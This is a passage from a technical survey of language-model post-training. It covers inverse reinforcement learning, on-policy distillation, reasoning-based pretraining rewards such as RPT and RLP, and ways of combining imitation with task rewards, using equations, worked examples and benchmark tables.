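| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Cloning, then RLOO | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
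| RLOO | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Cloning the expert made both models worse, even though the expert was much stronger, but using the same solutions to train a reward helped. The size of the benefit in mathematics is uncertain for the smaller model, because its 1.8-point lead over RLOO comes largely from AIME 2024, where it solved three of the 30 problems and RLOO solved one. Without AIME, its lead is 0.5 points. The 4-billion-parameter model's lead is more robust, at 2.5 points without AIME.

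In another experiment, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, without a correctness score, and the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 13.6 points. Wu, Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method recovers the expert's hidden reward. The result shows that the learned reward is useful, but it doesn't establish that the reward matches the expert's. The standard algorithm also uses correctness to sort the examples that train the reward network, so the learned reward may contain that information even when the policy never receives it directly.

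### Using the identity in the other direction

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and solves for the reward. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, start from a known outcome reward and train the policy to satisfy nearly the same equation. There are no demonstrations. A frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ takes the place of the entropy term, and $V$ is the ordinary expected return. At the optimum,

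$$V(s_t) + \beta \Big( \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \mathrm{KL}(s_t) \Big) = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ is the divergence of the policy from the reference at that prefix and $\beta$ is the weight on it. With $\gamma = 1$, adding this up over a response cancels the intermediate values. If $R$ is the response's score and $\bar R$ is the average for its group, the policy should satisfy

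$$\sum_t \Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(s_t)\Big) = R - \bar R.$$

VIMPO penalises the squared difference between the two sides. It also uses each term in the sum as that token's advantage in a PPO-style update, so tokens can receive different amounts of credit without a critic.

This finer credit isn't available at the start of training. When the policy equals the reference, every term in the sum is zero, and the squared penalty gives each token in the response the same weight, proportional to $R - \bar R$, as in GRPO. The weights differ only after some tokens have become more probable than under the reference, and the PPO-style update then reinforces those tokens further. They are the tokens responsible for the better score only if the earlier uniform updates, over many samples, raised the probability of the right ones.

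In practice, a policy is also unlikely to come close to satisfying the equation. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.0005$, so for a correct response in a group where half are correct, the sum of the log-ratios minus the KL terms would have to reach 1,000. The penalty therefore mostly supplies a direction for training.

Kang and colleagues report that VIMPO beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, and that it lost less accuracy when they flipped 25% of the rewards. They tuned VIMPO's two extra settings and kept the shared settings the same for both methods, which may have favoured VIMPO somewhat.

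## Imitation rewards on text the model generates itself

Reinforcement learning on a reward computed from a model's own logits leaves the model mostly unchanged. A model can learn something new if the log-probabilities come from a stronger model instead. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token in it. The reward still measures imitation, but both the tokens and the prefixes come from the student. Other methods still derive the reward from a text corpus but let the model reason before it predicts the next token, so that ordinary text can be used to train reasoning.

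### The token reward in on-policy distillation

At prefix $s_t$ the student, $\pi_\theta$, samples a token $a_t$. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Averaging over the student's choices gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}[r_t] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big),$$

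so raising the expected reward at a prefix lowers the reverse KL divergence there. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and one forward pass scores the whole response.

The reward depends on $\theta$, so the product rule adds a second term to the gradient of the expected reward, the average of $-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$. That average is zero, so treating the reward as a constant doesn't change the expected gradient. In cross-entropy training, the corresponding term would cancel the entire gradient.

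Suppose the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the student generates C, the reward is $\log(0.1/0.2) = -0.693$. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(\mathrm{C})$ with respect to the logits is (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8), so the update is (+0.347, +0.208, −0.555). The negative reward shows that the student generates C too often, but not whether A or B should replace it. The reward for A is +0.182, and the reward for B is zero. Averaged over many samples, the update is (+0.115, +0.014, −0.129). The log-frequency reward with an entropy bonus gives the same average update if the teacher's probabilities replace the data frequencies.

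Drawing B produces no update, even though the student is wrong about both A and C. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) list such vanishing gradients as one of three weaknesses of the standard update, along with high variance and poor exploration where the teacher's corrections aren't informative enough.

### What a discount factor of zero leaves out

If three tokens have rewards of −0.1, −2.3 and −0.4, then $\gamma = 1$ gives them weights of −2.8, −2.7 and −0.4. With $\gamma = 0$, which Thinking Machines used, each token's weight is its own reward, so the second token's −2.3 doesn't affect the first token's weight.

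The omitted terms measure how a token affects later prefixes. Without them, training takes the student's prefixes as given and reduces the reverse KL at each one separately. This is close to DAgger, with a teacher model instead of a human expert.

If the student can match the teacher at every prefix, leaving these terms out doesn't change the optimum, because all the later divergences can fall to zero. The optimum can change if the student can't match the teacher everywhere. In the earlier example of a student that can't copy the expert after B, full credit lowered its use of B from 70% to 59%. With $\gamma = 0$ it stays at 70%, and the total divergence is 0.35 instead of 0.32. This difference is small, and adding up later rewards makes the updates noisier, which may help explain why Thinking Machines saw no benefit from a positive discount factor.

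Longer responses may be harder. A 2026 summary of the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* describes the token-level estimator as surprisingly brittle over long horizons.

A one-token horizon also depends on the teacher penalising a mistake at the token where the student makes it. Thinking Machines show this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher, which answers correctly by itself, gave its heaviest penalties to tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding reasoning.

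Thinking Machines call this reward "unhackable", in the sense that low KL always corresponds to behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But the teacher scores each token given everything the student has already written, including its errors, and likely behaviour isn't always successful. In the two-token task, a student that perfectly matched the expert would still choose the worse method 70% of the time.

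### Experiments with a teacher

Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD; Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of the method for language models. *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the supervised form of on-policy distillation. A supervised version can compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each student-written prefix and differentiate it directly, instead of rewarding one sampled token. With reverse KL and $\gamma = 0$, both forms have the same expected gradient, but the supervised one has no noise from sampling the token. It needs the teacher's full distribution, while the reward version needs only one number per token.

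Thinking Machines tested the reward version in 2025 on Qwen3-8B-Base. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with responses by another reasoning model, which brought the student to 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. They compared this with the estimated cost of reaching 70% by further fine-tuning:

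| Training after the 60% checkpoint | AIME 2024 | Teacher compute (FLOPs) | Student compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning up to 2 million prompts | About 70%, extrapolated | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the compute of fine-tuning if the fine-tuning data already exist, and about a thirtieth if a teacher has to generate them. These ratios are estimates because the fine-tuning result is an extrapolation. The calculation also overstates the compute for on-policy distillation, because it assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, while the experiment used Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better.

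The experiment followed earlier results from the Qwen team. Starting from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, the team reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

In a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the trained model's AIME score in fewer than ten steps. Because distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, they estimate that it used 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. But distillation only copied a policy that reinforcement learning had already found, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation can replace the search for a better policy.

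The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its accuracy on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts brought that score back up to 83%, and accuracy on company questions rose to 41%.

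Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own samples does not offer the same protection. In Thinking Machines' test with Qwen3-32B, it made the model worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The expected cross-entropy gradient is zero when the data come from the model itself, but the gradient of any finite batch is not, so the model drifts. In on-policy distillation from a frozen copy of the model, every token's reward starts at zero, and if the student drifts, the rewards push it back toward the copy.

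On-policy distillation works poorly when the student almost never produces the tokens it needs to learn. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.0001. Cross-entropy on the teacher's text would raise the token's logit by about 0.6 on average. On-policy distillation would raise it by only about 0.001, because the student rarely samples the token and gets its reward. This is why Thinking Machines fine-tune on teacher-written text first.

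Several other groups have adopted the approach. Within weeks, Tang (2025) published an open implementation in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL*. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as evidence of a shift toward this kind of training on model-written text, and Zhao and colleagues add DeepSeek V4. These reports are evidence that the approach is used at large scale, but adoption alone doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the final models.

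### Choosing another divergence

Reverse KL favours the teacher's most likely choices. Jin, Min and colleagues report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that this reduces the variety of the student's text and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. A developer might therefore want to use forward KL at the student's prefixes, but swapping one reward formula for the other isn't enough.

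Let $u = \pi_T(a)/\pi_\theta(a)$. Forward KL is $\mathbb{E}[u \log u]$ when written as an average over the student's tokens. Using $-u \log u$ as the reward leaves out part of the gradient, because this reward also depends on $\theta$ and its derivative doesn't average to zero. Zhao and colleagues include the missing term and find that the correct weight is $u$.

In the three-token example, the correct weights are 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C. These equal the averaged implicit rewards of cross-entropy, because cross-entropy minimises forward KL. Treating $-u \log u$ as a constant reward instead gives weights of −0.22, 0 and +0.35. The expected update would then lower the student's probability for A, which is already too low, and raise its probability for C, which is already too high.

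Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen3 students. With the uncorrected forward-KL weight, the student fell below its starting average of 38.4% on three mathematics competitions and dropped to zero on a tool-use test. With the corrected weight, it reached 46.4% in mathematics and 59.0% in tool use. Reverse KL still did slightly better, at about 49% and 60%. For reverse KL, the correction only adds a constant baseline, which raised the mathematics average by 0.03 points and the tool-use score by 1.5. The tool-use test has 68 problems, so 1.5 points is one problem. All the scores come from each method's best checkpoint.

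### Rewarding thoughts for predicting text

On-policy distillation requires a teacher. A corpus can supply the reward instead if the model writes a chain of reasoning, or "thought", before predicting the next token of the text. Training reinforces thoughts that lead to good predictions. The prefix before the thought comes from the corpus, and the model writes every token of the thought.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a match reward in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT). At each chosen position in a text, RPT samples eight responses, each with a thought and a prediction. A prediction earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the eight scores to set a weight for each response, which applies to all its tokens.

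Despite its name, the experiment didn't start from an untrained network. Dong and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, and trained it for 1,000 steps on competition mathematics problems and their solutions. A smaller model filtered out positions where the next token was easy to predict. The table gives the accuracy of next-token prediction on held-out text from the same collection, as a percentage:

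| Method of prediction | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, before RPT | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| After a thought, before RPT | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After a thought, after RPT | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before RPT, the model predicted much worse when it thought first. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to do an unfamiliar task, and the gain over direct prediction was only 3 to 4 points. Each prediction also required a thought, which could run to thousands of tokens.

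Training also raised the model's scores on other tasks. When it reasoned before answering, its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Dong and colleagues point out that it beat a 32-billion-parameter model by about 15 points on MMLU-Pro, but the larger model had to answer without reasoning. The original 14-billion-parameter model also beat the larger model when allowed to reason.

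As a test of RPT as preparation for further training, they applied ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| With more next-token training on the same text | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| With RPT | 56.3 | 58.3 |

RPT gave a better starting point, though later training improved each model by about the same amount. The collapse after next-token training is probably weak evidence about pretraining in general, because the model was a reasoning model fine-tuned on text without its usual thoughts. The test set had only 200 questions.

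The match reward favours always guessing the most likely token, a drawback it also has in plain next-token prediction. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues more generally that a next-token reward is only a proxy, since a text can continue in several valid ways. The signal can also be very sparse. With the prompt used for training, at least one of the initial model's eight attempts was correct only 8.5% of the time. When all eight fail, GRPO gives them all zero weight.

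### RLP and the gain in log-probability

The RLP method replaces the match with a graded reward. Let $c_t$ be a thought written after the corpus prefix $x_{<t}$, and let $\bar p$ be a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. The reward is

$$r(c_t) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t)}{\bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The model calculates the probability of the observed token $x_t$ directly instead of having to guess the token, so even a thought that raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gets a positive reward.

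In its main settings, *RLP* samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens at a prefix, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average reward from each score. It then scales the difference by 16/15 and applies it to every token in that thought through a PPO-style update. It uses no separate next-token loss.

Suppose the baseline gives the observed token a probability of 0.2. One thought raises this to 0.5 and earns a reward of +0.92, while another lowers it to 0.1 and earns −0.69. If these two thoughts were the whole group, the scaling factor would be 2 and their advantages would be +1.61 and −1.61.

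The baseline's 0.2 has no effect on those advantages, because every thought at a prefix is compared with the same baseline and subtracting the group average cancels it. *RLP* says the slowly moving baseline discourages reward hacking, but under the published algorithm, changing the baseline would not change the update. The baseline is useful because it makes a reward of zero mean that a thought neither helps nor hurts.

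That zero lets *RLP* connect the reward to cross-entropy. Let $q$ be the distribution of the next token in the data. For a fixed prefix and thought, averaging over $x_t \sim q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r(c_t)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})]}_{\text{loss without the thought}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t)]}_{\text{loss with the thought}}.$$

If a thought changes the toy prediction from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to the data frequencies of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), its reward is +0.18 when A occurs, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. The reward for C is negative even though the new prediction is perfectly calibrated. The average reward is 0.040, exactly the fall in cross-entropy from 0.938 to 0.898.

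Averaging this equation over thoughts and text positions shows that the average token reward equals the improvement in cross-entropy per token. The rewards can be summed across positions because each thought affects only one prediction and the next prefix comes from the corpus. The thought must also depend only on the prefix, since otherwise it could copy the token being predicted.

The identity describes what the reward measures, but the training step uses only part of the gradient of the expected reward. Since the reward depends on $\theta$, the full gradient includes an ordinary cross-entropy term for predicting $x_t$ after the thought. RLP drops this term by holding the reward constant, and the term doesn't average to zero unless the predictions already match the data. The paper's argument that each step improves the objective on average leaves out this dependence. RLP also compares the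 model with recent versions of itself, so a positive reward shows that thinking helps, but not that the model has become better at predicting without thinking.

### One token or a whole thought

Wu and colleagues remark in *Diversity or Precision?* that next-token reasoning is analogous to standard pretraining if the reasoning is removed. Removing the thought from RPT leaves a one-token episode in which the model samples a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the actual next token. The prefix and horizon are the same as in pretraining, but the match reward lacks the $1/\pi$ factor, so it has a different optimum. Removing the thought from RLP leaves no sampled action for a policy gradient to reinforce. The remaining reward is the log score minus a baseline, and differentiating it directly gives the cross-entropy gradient.

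Adding the thought extends the episode from one token to hundreds or thousands, although the target is still a single corpus token. *RLP* calls its reward dense because any position in a text can provide one. Within a thought, though, the reward is sparse:

| Method | What the model writes | Reward | Tokens that share one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, $\gamma = 0$ | A response | Log-ratio to a teacher | 1 |
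| RPT | A thought and a prediction | 1 for a match | The whole output, up to 8,192 |
| RLP | A thought | Gain in log-probability | The whole thought, up to 2,048 |

RLP gives equal credit to a useful observation and a mistake in the same thought. Its graded reward compares whole thoughts more precisely than a match does, but it doesn't show which part of the thought helped.

### Results and costs of RLP

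*RLP* starts from pretrained base models. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of general pretraining text and compared it with a copy that received ordinary next-token training on the same text. Both then went through identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
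|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More next-token training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP uses far more computation on each piece of text, so the team also compared it with next-token training at equal compute. RLP averaged 43.4 after training on 170 million tokens, while next-token training averaged 38.0 after 6 billion. In another test, which matched both compute and the number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT 35.7. When the two used the same text but RPT rewarded more positions, the gap was only 1.7 points.

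RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 42.8 to 61.3, but after post-training the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. The original model had scored 25% on GPQA, the same as random guessing on this four-option test, so some of the early gain probably came from learning to reason and answer in a usable format. Accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2% before post-training but ended higher than the comparison model's. The largest model tested, Qwen3-14B-Base, improved from 60.7 to 65.0.

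Thoughts need to be long enough to be useful. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 before RLP. Its average fell to 11.5 when thoughts were limited to 64 tokens during RLP, and to 24.7 when the limit was 512. With a limit of 2,048, the average rose to 42.2, and doubling that limit barely changed it.

This means RLP takes a lot of compute to apply to a whole corpus. The team rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. In a 200-step run with 512 documents per step, they rewarded about 100,000 of 170 million tokens and generated 1.6 million thoughts to do so. Pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, so rewarding every token this way would be impractical.

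Other methods have the model reason at fewer points in the text. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses a match reward only where the model is uncertain about the next token and trains on the remaining tokens with ordinary cross-entropy. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has the model think once and then predict the whole following passage. It first fine-tunes the model on text with added thoughts from a teacher, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the thoughts. Each thought covers many corpus tokens, which reduces the computation per token, but the model also writes the predicted passage itself, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the prediction.

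## Combining imitation with a task reward

A model can match a corpus or a teacher and still get the wrong answer, so developers who want right answers usually start with imitation and then apply reinforcement learning with a task reward. Imitation often continues during the reinforcement learning, as a penalty for moving away from the model first trained by imitation.

### The KL penalty as an imitation reward

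Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the imitator and $R(x,y)$ an outcome reward. The usual objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing the divergence out token by token gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[R(x,y) + \beta \sum_t \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \beta H(\pi).$$

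The model therefore gets a task reward at the end of the response, an imitation reward of $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at every token, and an entropy bonus. Without the task reward, this is on-policy distillation with the old model as the teacher, where each token is credited with the rewards from that token through the end of the response.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

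where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta \log \pi^* - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The best policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.4, and the success rate is $0.2 \times 7.4 / (0.2 \times 7.4 + 0.8)$, or about 65%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000 and the success rate is over 99.9%. But if the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ succeeds only about 2% of the time.

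Training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. In the two-token task, 27% of the expert's responses are correct and open with A, and 28% are correct and open with B. If training can change the answer as well as the opening, a policy with a very small $\beta$ always answers correctly but still opens with A only 49% of the time, because it keeps the relative probabilities learned by imitation.

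### Filtered imitation

A simpler way to combine the two is to sample responses from the model, keep the successful ones and clone them. STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023) both repeat these steps over multiple rounds. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward.

Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. Among the responses that pass the filter, each successful response $y$ has probability $\pi(y \mid x)/p$. On the first update, the model being trained is still the one that wrote them, so the gradient of their average log-likelihood is

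$$\sum_{y:\,R=1} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{y:\,R=1} \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

This is the policy gradient of the success rate, divided by the success rate $p$. At $p = 0.2$, it is five times the policy gradient.

For a single prompt, the division only changes the step size. With many prompts, its effect depends on how the developer pools the data. If the developer keeps every success from an equal number of attempts per prompt, easy prompts contribute more examples and the update is proportional to the ordinary policy gradient of the average success rate. Keeping an equal number of successes per prompt averages $\nabla p / p$ instead, which gives hard prompts much more weight. In expectation, this is the full-series gradient from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

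After the first update, the model differs from the one that wrote the responses. Further cloning moves it towards the old model's distribution restricted to successful responses, and $\pi^*$ approaches the same distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero. Filtered imitation and weakly penalised reinforcement learning therefore have the same target for a given prompt, but cloning minimises the forward KL divergence and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse.

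### What failed responses add

Filtered imitation discards every failure. With fresh samples, this doesn't change the average direction of training. If successes get a reward of +1 and failures get zero, the expected gradient is $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the probability of success. Giving failures −1 instead only doubles the gradient to $2\nabla p$.

The situation changes when developers reuse responses for many updates. If an older policy $\mu$ wrote the data, applying the same +1 and −1 rewards without correction maximises

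$$\sum_{\text{successes}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) - \sum_{\text{failures}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y).$$

The sum over successes can't exceed zero, but the term for failures has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of one failed response from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ improves the objective as much as lowering it from 1 to $10^{-3}$, even though it has almost no effect on the model's success rate. Training keeps lowering the same logits, which eventually damages the other text the model generates, because all responses share the same parameters. If training used fresh samples instead, the model would almost never generate this response, so training would stop penalising it.

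Importance sampling would correct this, but the ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ can be enormous for a whole response, and it gives almost no weight to a successful response that the current model has become unlikely to write. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) treats the two kinds of response differently:

$$\sum_{R > 0} \mu(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) + \sum_{R < 0} \mu(y) \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}, 1\right) R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y).$$

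Successes get ordinary supervised fine-tuning at full weight. A failure that has become a hundred times less probable gets a weight of 0.01, so training pushes its probability down less strongly. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper bound, and that any positive minimum weight on failures would remove the bound.

In tests on Llama 3 8B with 16 sampled solutions to each GSM8K training problem, uncorrected REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, then collapsed until most of its outputs lacked an answer in the required form. Training on successes alone was stable but reached a substantially lower accuracy than TOPR.

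Part of TOPR's gain comes from better formatting. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model to check solutions to harder problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while the share of verdicts the software couldn't parse fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unparseable verdicts counted as wrong, accuracy on the rest rose from about 50% to 72%, so the model also got better at checking solutions.

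The limit on the weights seems to matter more for stability than for peak accuracy. Plain importance sampling did as well as TOPR under the default settings, which also limited the size of each gradient. When the team relaxed the gradient limit and raised the share of failures to 60%, plain importance sampling left 31% of solutions unusable, compared with 12% before training. TOPR still improved on the original model.

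With reused data, the baseline also controls the relative weight of successes and failures. Subtracting $c$ from rewards of +1 and −1 gives successes a weight of $1 - c$ and failures a weight of $1 + c$ in magnitude, so $c = -1$ discards the failures. Accuracy was highest when successes made up about 10–20% of the weighted data. For a dataset that is half successes, this corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, although the average reward is zero. In a related test over several rounds, the team kept one success per problem and filled the rest of the batch with failures. This raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection.

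### Fitting a reward-weighted target directly

Sampling from the model is unnecessary if a developer can sample from the target distribution itself. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, did this for speech recognition and translation, where each input comes with a reference output $y^\star$. They define a target

$$q(y \mid y^\star) \propto e^{r(y, y^\star)/\tau},$$

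where $r$ is minus the number of edits needed to turn $y$ into $y^\star$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Their method, RAML, draws altered versions of the reference from $q$ and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy, which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$. Reinforcement learning with the same reward and an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$. The optimum is the same if the model can represent $q$, but RAML draws from a fixed distribution and never has to generate text during training.

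RAML draws a sample by choosing a number of edits and then making that many random changes to the reference. By the paper's count, a ten-word sentence with a vocabulary of 1,000 has about 21,000 versions one edit away. At $\tau = 0.2$, these versions together are 141 times as likely as the original. Norouzi and colleagues report that RAML beat maximum likelihood on both tasks, and that the model rarely saw an unaltered reference under the best settings.

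RAML can still favour an output with a lower expected reward when an input has several valid references. Suppose BAA, ABA and AAB are equally common references, and the reward is minus the number of tokens that differ from the reference. The sequence AAA differs from each in one place, so its average reward is −1, while each reference averages −1.33. But at $\tau = 1$, RAML's target makes each reference 15% more likely than AAA. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) analyses RAML's behaviour with unlimited data and proposes a modified target whose most probable output has the best expected reward.

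Sampling from $q$ is the larger obstacle. A developer can do it for translation by randomly editing a reference, but there is no similar way to draw correct proofs. For tasks like proofs, the developer has to sample from a model and weight each response by $e^{R/\beta}$. With a pass/fail reward and a very small $\beta$, this method again amounts to filtered imitation.

### Separate stages or one mixed loss

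Imitation training usually finishes before training on the task reward begins. Another option is to combine them in every update by adding a cross-entropy loss on demonstrations to the reinforcement learning loss. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one reason to do this is that a separate fine-tuning stage can introduce too much bias for later training to correct.

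A fixed mixture has its own bias, though. In the two-token task with the answer probabilities held fixed, the demonstrations open with A 30% of the time, while always opening with A maximises the reward. If we add the demonstrations' average log-likelihood to the success rate with a weight of 0.5, the best policy opens with A 55% of the time. A weight of 0.1 gives 87%. Using a KL penalty towards the expert instead, with the same weights, gives 54% and 98%. The log-likelihood term holds the policy back more strongly near 100% because it falls to minus infinity as the probability of B approaches zero, whereas the KL penalty stays finite.

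Many mixed methods therefore change the weight during training. Hybrid Post-Training, from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), adjusts the ratio of the two losses based on the model's current performance. The survey also describes CHORD, which raises the weight on demonstration tokens only where the model is uncertain, and SRFT, which uses entropy to set most of its weights.

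*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests a rule with no such schedule. Each update combines 512 responses from the model with between 4 and 64 demonstrations, and averages the loss over all their tokens. Demonstration tokens get a weight of 1 and failed responses get zero. If successful responses also have a weight of 1 and all the texts are equally long, the influence of imitation automatically falls as the model improves, but never reaches zero. For example, 32 demonstrations make up 56% of the weighted examples when the model's success rate is 5%, and 7% when it is 80%.

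*Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) makes the more general objection to such rules that changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict between a high-bias imitation gradient and a high-variance reinforcement learning gradient. The two-token example supports this for a fixed weight, because no amount of training takes the policy to 100%. If the weight on demonstrations falls to zero, the final optimum depends on the reward alone, and the demonstrations affect only where the search begins.

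Mixed methods are also hard to compare fairly because they often use extra information, such as the graded answers that were available to Group Fine-Tuning but not to DFT.

In some cases, the mixture follows from a single objective. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies models that write a chain of reasoning $z$ before an answer, with the log-probability of a reference answer $a^\star$ as the reward. The gradient is

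$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a^\star \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^\star \mid x, z)\big].$$

The left-hand term is a policy gradient for the reasoning, and the right-hand term is supervised fine-tuning on the answer. Using the probability itself as the reward would multiply the supervised term by $\pi(a^\star \mid x, z)$, so a model that gives the reference answer almost no probability would learn very little from it.

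### Why reward helps after imitation: the parity task

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can learn a correct method from its corpus and still fail to use it. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the task is to find their product, called the parity. The corpus contains short solutions, which give only the final product, and long ones, which give every running product. For the input −1, +1, −1, the short solution is +1 and the long one is −1, −1, +1.

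The long format is easy to learn because each step multiplies the previous result by one more number. The short format requires the model to combine all $d$ numbers in a single prediction, which researchers believe takes exponentially many examples to learn. In practice, the model learns the long format and guesses at random when it uses the short one.

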